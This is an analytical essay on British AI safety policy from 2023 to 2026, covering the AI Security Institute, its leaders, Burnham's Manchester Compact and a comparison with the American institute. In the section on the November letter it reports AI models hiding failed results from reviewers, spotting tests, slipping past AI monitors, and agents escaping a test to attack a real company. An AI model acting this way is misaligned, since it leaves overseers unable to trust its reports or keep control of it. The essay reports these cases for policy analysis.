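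None of this changed the law. Ministers said only that they would "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to better protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from AI. The risks they listed included losing control of an autonomous system, which was new for a cybersecurity bill. They would also look at how companies or services might identify and report near misses. But protecting services from dangerous models is different from regulating the companies that build them, and the announcement placed no duty on developers to let AISI test their models.

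In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) came closer to promising a law than he had in September, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary." He had no power to stop a release, so he appealed to companies' conscience, telling them to listen to their own scientists and, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

Narayan compared AISI to the factory inspectorate. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, he said, but they achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed four inspectors to enforce them. He concluded that expert institutions matter as much as legislation. The comparison is a good one, but it also supports his critics, because the inspectors enforced an act of Parliament that let them enter any mill. AISI had over a hundred technical experts, but it could examine an unreleased model only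 if the developer agreed.

The government was more willing to legislate about harms that the public could see. Narayan said he was proud to have banned the use of AI to make intimate images of people without their consent, and to have announced the ban on social media for under-16s. But he argued that no country could deal with the most powerful models alone. AISI would help shape international technical standards, and that afternoon it published a first list of areas needing progress.

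His department also said that AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with the leading developers and the American government. Cooperation had therefore continued despite the refusal that Davey had complained about, but the refusal meant that the institute's access could depend on negotiations each time the companies had something new.

### The letter of 29 November

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham on Sunday 29 November about recursive self-improvement, the possibility that AI systems will build better AI systems without human involvement and so speed up their own development. The four-page letter was listed under the AI Security Institute (2026) when No 10 published it the next day.

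They began by noting that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this made development faster. They then argued that control was not keeping up. In a passage that Faisal quoted, they wrote that there were "no known methods" for making sure that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". They added that there was no reliable evidence that existing techniques would make more capable systems safe. They warned that as AI systems took over more of the work of developing AI, progress might accelerate while people became less able to monitor it.

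Much of the evidence came from the companies, and some came from AISI's tests. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported the figures on cyberattacks, and ai-monitor and Faisal reported most of the rest.

| Subject | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI's share of research | AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February |
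| Use of agents | Each OpenAI researcher directed nearly six eight-hour days of agents' work per working day, up from half a day early in the year |
| Speed of progress | METR, an independent testing organisation, estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as before |
| Cyber capabilities | The length of task that AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months; by February it was doubling in under five |
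| Human review | About 30,000 agents worked at once on Anthropic's internal platform; people read about 50 of some 100,000 records that automatic monitoring had flagged |
| AI as a monitor | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of known violations by another model, and 51% when it could read that model's reasoning |
| Awareness of tests | GPT-6.2 Astra suspected that it was being tested in 85% of runs |

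The figures on research leave little doubt that the companies now depend on AI to develop AI. Agents completed nearly half of OpenAI's research tasks lasting several hours without help, and the company had for the first time put a model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in its "High" category for AI self-improvement. It is harder to say where this leads. A company whose AI does a quarter of the research may still find that computing power, or the judgement its people supply, limits how fast it can go. METR's estimate is therefore the most useful figure here, because it concerns the speed of progress and not the amount of work. (METR was one of Hogarth's first partners in 2023, under its old name, ARC Evals.)

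With a doubling time of five months instead of eight, the tasks that AI can manage become more than five times as long in a year, rather than nearly three times. AISI had found that the strongest models released since February were improving faster still.

The evidence about oversight is the most worrying part, because the weaknesses add up. People can read only about one flagged record in 2,000, so the companies need AI to do most of the checking. But one of the best available models was an unreliable checker, and it did worse when it could see the reasoning of the model it was checking, perhaps because a fluent excuse made a violation look acceptable. The other obvious safeguard is to test models before they are deployed, which relies on them behaving the same way when nobody is examining them.

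A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently as a result, although Faisal reported that AISI had also found GPT-6.2 Astra hiding failed results from reviewers. The number of unread records at Anthropic also does not show how many of them were serious. The Hugging Face attack is stronger evidence in one respect, because the agents got out of their test and attacked a real company without the developer noticing.

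Ai-monitor also pointed out that companies use their most capable models internally for months before any public body can examine them, and may never release some of them. AISI has specialised since 2023 in pre-deployment testing, which happens before the public gets a model but possibly long after the model has begun helping to build its successor. A law that applied only when a model was released would also miss this period of internal use.

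De Zoete and Burnikell called it "highly uncertain" how far AI's role in its own development would go, including whether AI could ever develop itself without people. They were also cautious about their main conclusion, writing "We believe, though remain highly uncertain" that on the current course capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They presented this to Burnham as a serious possibility supported by several kinds of evidence, but didn't say when it might happen.

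It is much less clear what they wanted Burnham to do. Neither Faisal, ai-monitor nor the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), mentioned a request for money, staff or legal powers. When Ilott and Leung ran AISI in 2024, they called the promised law a critical step. Their successors may have asked for it again, but the argument that followed shows no sign of such a request.

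### Burnham's statement and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the Commons committees question the prime minister. Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, asked how he would protect the country from AI systems that were advancing faster than anyone's ability to keep them safe. Burnham answered that he wanted that day to be "the start of a new conversation about AI". According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham said AISI's letter had arrived the day before and asked to read out two of its key passages.

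Burnham's language was stronger than the letter's. He said the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" as AI advanced towards systems that could build themselves. But he also read out De Zoete and Burnikell's uncertainty about whether AI would ever get that far, along with their conclusion, and told the committee that the future was not "all doom" and that he did not want to be alarmist. He gave his central demand in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026): "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He followed this with a two-page *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026) that evening.

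He asked other governments to adopt four principles, which Faisal summarised:

- human control at every level, meaning that AI follows people's instructions and they can always step in;
- transparency, which would have developers disclose the risks they find and promptly report anything that goes wrong;
- verification, in which experts from outside the companies check their work;
- AI for good, so that the public can trust it to serve science and medicine and not criminals.

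Burnham hoped to turn these into an agreement called the Manchester Compact at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. He accepted that the world had to act sooner. AISI was to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, and would share its expertise with other countries. At home, a new cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, would oversee the work.

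Few governments would object to the principles as they stand. Verification and incident reporting will be more difficult, because they would require companies to do things they can now refuse to do. Britain declined to sign a declaration in Paris in 2025 partly because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance. The same complaint applied to Burnham's four principles until AISI's standards filled in the details.

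Burnham was also asking other countries for more than Britain itself required. Ministers wanted an international agreement before they introduced a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from MPs for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order is defensible because most of the companies concerned are American or Chinese, and a British law could not stop them from training a dangerous model elsewhere. But Britain could establish a domestic right to test models without waiting for the G20, and would then be in a better position to ask other countries to follow.

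### Calls for stronger powers

AISI's critics in these months mostly admired it. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) called the institute "highly effective" and credited it with finding dozens of weaknesses in models before release and bringing talented technical staff into government for less than industry would pay them. Ten other countries had set up similar bodies, often with British help. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri worried that this success depended on early access to the best models, which AISI had no legal power to demand. They thought it should prove its value beyond its relationships with the leading companies.

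In October 2026, Taylor asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Taylor thought it kept Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments, but was "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. The institute's staff need AI companies to trust them, and companies have more reason to withhold their models as politicians talk more about using the institute's findings to regulate.

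In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argued that the government should keep Labour's manifesto promise of binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In 2024 the case for such rules had relied on predictions of what AI might do, and Ritchie argued that these had now come true. The best systems in 2024 "could just about search the web independently". In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown security flaws, and the chancellor told banks to prepare for a major security event.

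Ritchie is right that the evidence has changed since ministers first put off the law. Ministers' best reply is that voluntary access still works well enough to be worth protecting, and AISI's detailed results on GPT-6.2 Astra support this. But as the letter presents them, those results concern systems that may become harder to test. A voluntary arrangement has to hold when a developer would most like to refuse access, and Anthropic's decision in September had already shown that it might not.

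### What moved the prime minister

The letter looks like part of a planned announcement and cannot be the main reason for Burnham's statement. He had linked AI rules to the G20 by 23 September, and in October Narayan said that the prime minister had made AI a central focus of the presidency. Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. By Monday, the day after that date, he had four principles, a cabinet committee and a name for an international agreement ready, which would be unusual if the letter had been unexpected. No 10 published its account of his remarks ten minutes before it published the letter.

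De Zoete and Burnikell may still have had influence. De Zoete had been running AISI since at least early September, and the institute was already preparing the standards that would go to the G20. The two could have been making the same case in private for weeks. The government has not published their advice, so nobody outside government can tell whether they persuaded Burnham or supplied evidence for something he had already decided.

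The G20 presidency explains the timing and form of the proposal better than it explains the choice of subject. Burnham needed a theme for 2027, and the Miami meeting was two weeks away. Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also described the compact as a plan for that presidency. But he could have promoted AI as a source of growth, as he had described it in July.

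Between July and November, AI agents carried out attacks that their developers had not intended, and there was a public dispute over access to Anthropic's model and warnings from inside the companies. In the last week of November a cyberattack forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. Burnham told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in importance since he took office.

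MPs also played a part. Byrne pointed out that the report on AI safety his side had published a fortnight earlier set out many of the principles Burnham adopted. Byrne naturally wants some of the credit, but the report did come first. Incidents and rapidly improving models probably did most to convince Burnham that the problem was urgent, while the presidency gave him an occasion to address it. The advisers' contribution is easiest to see in the principles themselves, especially the emphasis on human control and independent checks, which AISI had worked on since 2023.

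## Did keeping the people change the policy?

By autumn 2026, people from the 2023 group held senior posts in both of the government's central AI bodies. Since 2023, policy had shifted from safety to growth, then partly back towards safety. Their holding these posts does not show that they caused or softened either shift.

If the advisers and officials moderated the turn to growth, safety work should have survived best where they controlled it and worst where ministers or the Treasury decided without them. If they recast safety as security and growth policy, the new aims and phrases should appear first in documents they wrote, and ministers should have adopted them later. If they made little difference, policy should have changed whenever the prime minister, the budget or the news changed, regardless of who held these jobs.

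The moderating explanation is the hardest to refute, because an admirer can credit the advisers with every success and blame every failure on their lack of authority. A fair assessment should settle what they controlled before judging the results. AISI's leaders could choose research topics, recruits and most publications, within a budget and remit that ministers set. Clifford could make recommendations, and Leung could warn the prime minister. None of them could introduce a bill, allocate money or rename a public body.

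The explanations are also compatible. A director might protect his researchers by agreeing to call their work "security", which would be both moderating and recasting.

### How advisers influence a government

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how a person with an idea gets a government to adopt it. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that public problems, policy proposals and political events develop largely independently. Specialists may work on a proposal for years before anyone in power wants it. Then an election or a crisis opens a "policy window", and a policy entrepreneur attaches the proposal to a problem the government is anxious to solve.

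Clifford fits this description well. Labour's problem was weak growth. In April 2023 he had advised on a taskforce meant to build national capability and spread AI use, which Sunak redirected to safety within months. After the election, Clifford could offer Labour a much larger version of the original idea. But Kingdon's entrepreneurs generally use a policy window that somebody else has opened, and Labour had committed itself to growth before it hired Clifford. On this account, he deserves more credit for the form of the policy than for its direction.

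Peter Haas, another American political scientist, studied what he called epistemic communities. In a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*, he defined them as networks of specialists who agree on what causes a problem, how to test claims about it, and what policy should achieve. Governments turn to them when a subject is too uncertain for ministers to judge alone. Their influence lasts longer if members get official posts. In his earlier work on the Mediterranean, Haas found that governments were keener on pollution controls where marine scientists and ecologists had gained government posts.

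AISI's research staff are a community of this kind. They broadly agree that very capable models could escape human control and that testing can reveal some of the danger in time. The 2023 group as a whole was not such a community, because it also included investors, a diplomat, a political strategist and a civil servant with no background in AI. Clifford and Ian Hogarth disagreed about whether the opportunities or the dangers should come first. There is therefore little reason to expect that the whole group pushed policy the same way.

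### Eight decisions

The table lists eight decisions of the Labour governments. "None known" means that no public document or news report connects any of the summit's organisers to the decision, though they may still have been consulted.

| Decision | Who decided | Summit-era figures with a say | What changed | Explanation it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw £1.3 billion for computing, August 2024 | Peter Kyle and the Treasury | None known | Researchers lost promised machines, some of which ministers later restored | Little difference |
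| Create the Sovereign AI Unit, January 2025 | Keir Starmer and Kyle | Clifford proposed it | Up to £500 million for British AI companies | Recasting, weakly, since Clifford worked on growth before safety |
| Rename AISI, February 2025 | Kyle | Hogarth endorsed it in public | New name; no more work on bias | Recasting in the wording; moderating in the research |
| Give AISI £240 million, 2025 Spending Review | The Treasury and DSIT | Clifford had recommended support; Ilott was director | Funding stayed roughly level | Moderating, although Sunak had promised similar sums |
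| Pause the copyright exemption, 2025–26 | Liz Kendall | Clifford had favoured an exemption | AI companies did not get it | Little difference |
| Leave the frontier AI law out of the King's Speech, May 2026 | Starmer's government | Leung and Ilott held senior posts; their advice is unknown | AISI still had no legal powers | Little difference, or moderating without the authority to succeed |
| Abolish DSIT and move AISI, July 2026 | Andy Burnham | None known | AISI came closer to the prime minister | Little difference |
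| Propose the Manchester Compact, November 2026 | Burnham | De Zoete and Burnikell wrote to him | Human control of AI became a theme of Britain's G20 presidency | Moderating, with help from events |

The Sovereign AI Unit is the clearest case of a summit organiser changing what the government did. Labour had not promised such a unit. Clifford proposed it, and ministers created and funded it. The case fits poorly with both explanations that give the advisers a large role, because Clifford was neither protecting safety work nor putting safety expertise to a new use. State support for British AI companies had never been part of that expertise.

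The best evidence for the moderating explanation is the Alignment Project, an AISI programme too small to include in the table, which pays for outside research on alignment. In February 2026 AISI announced the project's first 60 grants and said new partners had brought its funds to £27 million. A minister focused on growth or policing would be unlikely to think of such a programme, but alignment was the specialism of Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist at the time. The staff had authority over research, and their work on alignment, which has no obvious commercial or policing use, grew for a year after Kyle changed the institute's name.

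The renaming and the law support that explanation less than they first appear to. AISI's leaders could not have stopped Kyle from dropping bias, so his decision does not count against them. But for the same reason, research on bias is a poor measure of how hard they tried, especially since they had already moved away from the subject. If Leung and Ilott had no authority over the law, the main piece of frontier AI policy, keeping them in their posts was a weak form of protection.

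### Who wrote the new language

Ministers and their departments seem to have linked AI safety to growth before the advisers did, which suggests that the advisers did not recast safety as growth policy. In April 2023, Michelle Donelan argued that safety would help businesses to adopt AI. Clifford was starting to advise her department that month, so he may have contributed to the argument, but it is obvious enough that others could have made it without him. When the UK government introduced the new safety institute in AISI's founding paper that November, it said that advanced AI could "drive economic growth and productivity" and that it was determined to seize these opportunities.

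Kyle's department, DSIT, used almost the same language when he renamed the institute. Its press release, which the defence and aerospace trade body ADS reprinted as *UK AI Security Institute established*, said that AISI would raise public confidence in AI and "drive its uptake across the economy". Kyle called the changes "the logical next step". In a written statement, DSIT argued in more martial terms that the government had a duty to use its influence over AI "to defend our democratic way of life". Hogarth contributed one supportive quotation. Officials or Kyle's political advisers probably drafted the rest, and nobody has shown that Clifford or AISI's leaders supplied the phrases.

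AISI's staff kept the older vocabulary. On its home page in October 2026, the AI Security Institute still said that governments must help to make advanced AI "safe, secure and beneficial", and it listed work on AI's impacts as well as its capabilities. This counts against the idea that the researchers had come to see themselves as security officials. But wording on a website commits the institute to little, and Parliament and the Treasury hear the ministers' description instead.

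### What changed while the staff stayed

Ministers' statements about the frontier AI law are a rough test of whether events mattered more than advisers, because the subject and several of the advisers stayed the same for eighteen months. In March 2025 Clark told an MP that the government was "clear in its ambition to bring forward legislation" on the most powerful systems. When another MP asked about compulsory safety assessments for dangerous AI in April 2026, Narayan replied that regulators should deal with the vast majority of systems at the point of use, and that AISI's role was to build up evidence.

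By August he was more open to the idea. Agents from AI companies had by then attacked real organisations, and he told Reuters that the government would "of course" look at regulation to force testing if that seemed the right tool, according to ITPro's *Reports*. In October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Narayan was AI minister throughout this change, and Ilott and Leung were in government for all or most of it, but the prime minister had changed and the attacks had taken place.

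Of the two, the news probably mattered more. Burnham's first announcements on AI were about public services and growth, and some close observers of technology policy thought he was losing interest in it. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026), the technology consultant Rachel Coldicutt forecast that technology policy would "recede" for a period. Tom Hollywood of the consultancy DGA Group found it hard to see the end of DSIT as anything but a sign that the sector was being "deprioritised", according to Computer Weekly's *Will digital government recover from DSIT breakup?*. Four months later Burnham was to chair a cabinet committee on AI. The forecasts were reasonable on the evidence available in July, but the summer's incidents made them out of date.

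Funding followed a similar pattern. AISI's budget barely changed in 2025, when its founders and allies held influential posts across government. The Treasury gave it another £120 million in October 2026, after the incidents.

There is still a good argument that the staff mattered. When Burnham wanted proposals in the autumn, AISI already had expertise in testing, a list of technical standards to work on and figures on how fast AI was improving. This fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window, an opening for people who have a proposal ready. An institute that had lost its researchers in 2025 probably could not have replaced them in four months. AISI's staff also affect how ministers interpret events, because a prime minister relies on experts to tell him whether an attack by AI agents is a freak accident or an early sign of something worse.

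### The American institute

The United States set up an AI Safety Institute at about the same time as Britain, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In both countries the governing party lost an election in 2024, but the American institute did not keep its leaders.

Elizabeth Kelly, director of the US AI Safety Institute, announced in early February 2025 that she was leaving, according to Fortune (2025). NIST had lost its director a few weeks before. On 19 February Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss its probationary employees, including staff at the institute. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship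 and regulations" imposed in the name of national security.

The following year was worse for America's AI safety agency, which lost two directors. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, who was new to the job, after realising that he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Washington Post reporting cited by MeriTalk. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026). By October the agency had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

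| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Ilott, then Adam Beaumont, then de Zoete as director; Leung and Irving in senior posts until 2026 | Kelly left in February 2025; two directors came and went in 2026; the head of NIST is acting director |
| Staff | More than 100 technical experts | Less than a third of AISI's staff |
| Annual budget | £66 million, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million or $15 million, depending on the source |
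| Mandate | Misuse, crime, loss of control, alignment, human influence and societal resilience | "Demonstrable risks" such as cyber, biological and chemical threats; foreign AI; opposing burdensome foreign regulation |
| Testing | Voluntary access to the leading models, interrupted in September 2026 | Voluntary agreements with the leading American developers; more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
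| Publication | Continues, though AISI keeps many results confidential | Stopped in 2026 |
| Place in government | DSIT until July 2026, then the Cabinet Office | Commerce Department, reporting informally to the White House |
| Basis in law | None; ministers dropped the promised law from their programme | None; a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 |

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, put the American centre's budget at $10 million, about an eighth of Britain's. IFP, a Washington think tank, put the operating budget at $15 million and estimated that the centre needed at least $84 million a year, close to what Britain already spends, to do everything the administration had asked of it.

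The American centre did better at testing than these figures suggest. It signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and renegotiated its older ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often gave it versions of their models with safeguards weakened or removed, and it could test in classified settings. A government can apparently keep up a good deal of pre-deployment testing even when it replaces directors this often.

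The public lost access to the centre's results. In a letter of 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd raised reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its findings (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Donald Trump had just told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Budd asked the White House to let the centre keep working alongside them and publish where possible. By November, the centre was still publishing nothing.

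Both governments also narrowed the official purpose of their institutes in the first half of 2025. Apart from crime, the threats Kyle listed when he explained the British institute's new name to MPs were much the same as those Lutnick listed a few months later. If the British staff had been able to protect the wording, the two lists would probably have differed more. The difference was in the research, because AISI went on studying alignment and loss of control, neither of which Lutnick's statement mentioned.

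The Americans went further than Labour on legal status. In June 2026, the House science committee approved a bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is only one stage in Congress, but Labour had not introduced a bill. Trump's executive order that summer, however, asked developers to submit new models for voluntary review, according to Stanciuc. It did not create the duty a peer had described in the Lords.

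### What two cases can show

The comparison is good evidence that AISI's survival was not guaranteed, since a new government can let such an institute lose its leaders, name and public voice in under two years. The comparison is much weaker evidence that keeping the staff saved AISI.

Too much else differed between Britain and the United States to show that keeping the people changed the policy. Labour had promised in opposition to keep AISI and make it permanent, whereas Trump's administration set out to loosen federal oversight of AI. Sunak gave the British team £100 million at the start, so much of the funding gap probably dates from before either election. The policy may also have helped keep the people, because good researchers tend to stay where a government wants their work. The treatment of former company employees suggests that much depended on the politicians. In Washington, Burns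 reportedly lost the directorship within days because of a past job at Anthropic. In London, Leung became the prime minister's adviser despite her years at OpenAI, and officials were at first willing to let Clifford work for Anthropic while chairing a public research agency.

Britain's continuity was also a little weaker than it looks, because AISI had three directors in about two years. De Zoete was one of the institute's founders, but Beaumont came from GCHQ. The continuity was mainly among the researchers and the officials around them.

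A dispute in the autumn of 2026 showed how far British policy depended on decisions made in Washington. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had tested them. "Because they're American companies," an official explained. Anthropic seems to have been following its own government's wishes when it refused to submit its latest model that autumn, so the refusal is poor evidence of how it would treat AISI without such a request.

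The administration then reversed its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which relayed a Telegraph report of 11 October. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. But Anthropic had withheld its model by 9 September, so AISI probably went without it for at least a month.

In June, a minister told the Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. A peer warned in reply that Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to cut off everyone who was not an American citizen, according to Westminster Brief.

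De Zoete had spent years dealing with AI companies and foreign governments, but he could not prevent the September interruption. He may have helped to end it, but nobody has said so. A British law might not have prevented it either, because two American companies would have faced contradictory instructions from the British and American governments and would probably have obeyed the American one. The interruption is the strongest evidence that forces outside Whitehall mattered more than the people inside it. It also supports ministers' caution about legislation better than most of their own arguments do.

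### The arguments in print

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* comes closest to a published case for the moderating explanation. It argues that AISI has more influence across government than its American counterpart, works closely with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and employs people with close links to the rest of government. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the documents they published with recent models, credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. Most writing on the subject does not try to connect people with outcomes in this way. But AISI has almost six times the American centre's money and over three times its staff, so it should find more vulnerabilities, and finding them does not show that it changed government policy.

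Tom Skinner, a former special adviser at DSIT, defended continuity more broadly when Burnham was about to abolish the department. Computer Weekly quoted him as saying that "both parties built" Britain's AI record. The examples it reported were the Sovereign AI Unit, the Action Plan and investment in British AI. Curiously for a defence of three years' work under two parties, these were all growth policies and left out the institute, which was the part both parties had built.

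Khlaaf argued that AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory showed the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence. Most of AISI's research since then does not support this claim, but Leung's reported role in the agreement with Ukraine does.

Carvao (2025) argued that language about governing AI is "never neutral" and that the American institute's new name marked a choice of speed and competitiveness over public accountability. This fits the American case well, because Lutnick changed the mandate at the same time and told the centre to resist foreign regulation. The argument is weaker for Britain, where the researchers kept most of their old agenda under the new name.

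RUSI recorded a different complaint, that Clifford had become too influential in Whitehall for someone neither elected nor a civil servant. The think tank called the Action Plan a personal success for him and asked for openness about his influence and motives. Clifford was powerful on growth policy, but his defeat on copyright and ministers' failure to act on his request for quick decisions about frontier models suggest that his power was narrower than his critics feared.

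Hardly anyone has argued in print that the advisers made little difference, so the case for that view has to be pieced together from reports on budgets, elections and American policy. The timing of events supports it, but it doesn't easily explain the Sovereign AI Unit or the Alignment Project, which both look like the work of specific people with particular interests.

### The trouble with the evidence

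Almost all the advice that would settle the question is private. British freedom of information law lets departments withhold material about policy they are still forming, and most government records reach the National Archives only after about 20 years. The public can see what ministers decided and which advisers were in post, but rarely what an adviser recommended or whether the minister had already decided.

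Most accounts of influence come from official biographies and farewell tributes, whose writers have a reason to exaggerate it. Ministers have a reason to understate it when a policy fails or when they want the credit. Clifford's Action Plan is unusual because it shows what he recommended beside what ministers agreed to do. The letter from de Zoete and Burnikell is also public, but an equally urgent letter that contradicted the prime minister would probably not have been published.

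Parliament can question these people while they are in post, but that may be too soon. When Clifford gave evidence to a committee in 2023, he was in the last week of his summit job, according to a UK Parliament transcript, and it was too early to ask what had come of it.

Studying the people who stayed introduces a further bias. Ministers are more likely to keep advisers they find agreeable, and an adviser who loses an important argument may leave without explaining why. Nitarshan Rajkumar gave no reason when he left, so outsiders cannot tell whether he had lost such an argument. The most useful documents would be early drafts of the February 2025 renaming and any advice from Leung and Ilott on the frontier AI law. If AISI's leaders had objected to the renaming or pressed for the law, the moderating explanation would be considerably stronger, even though they lost.
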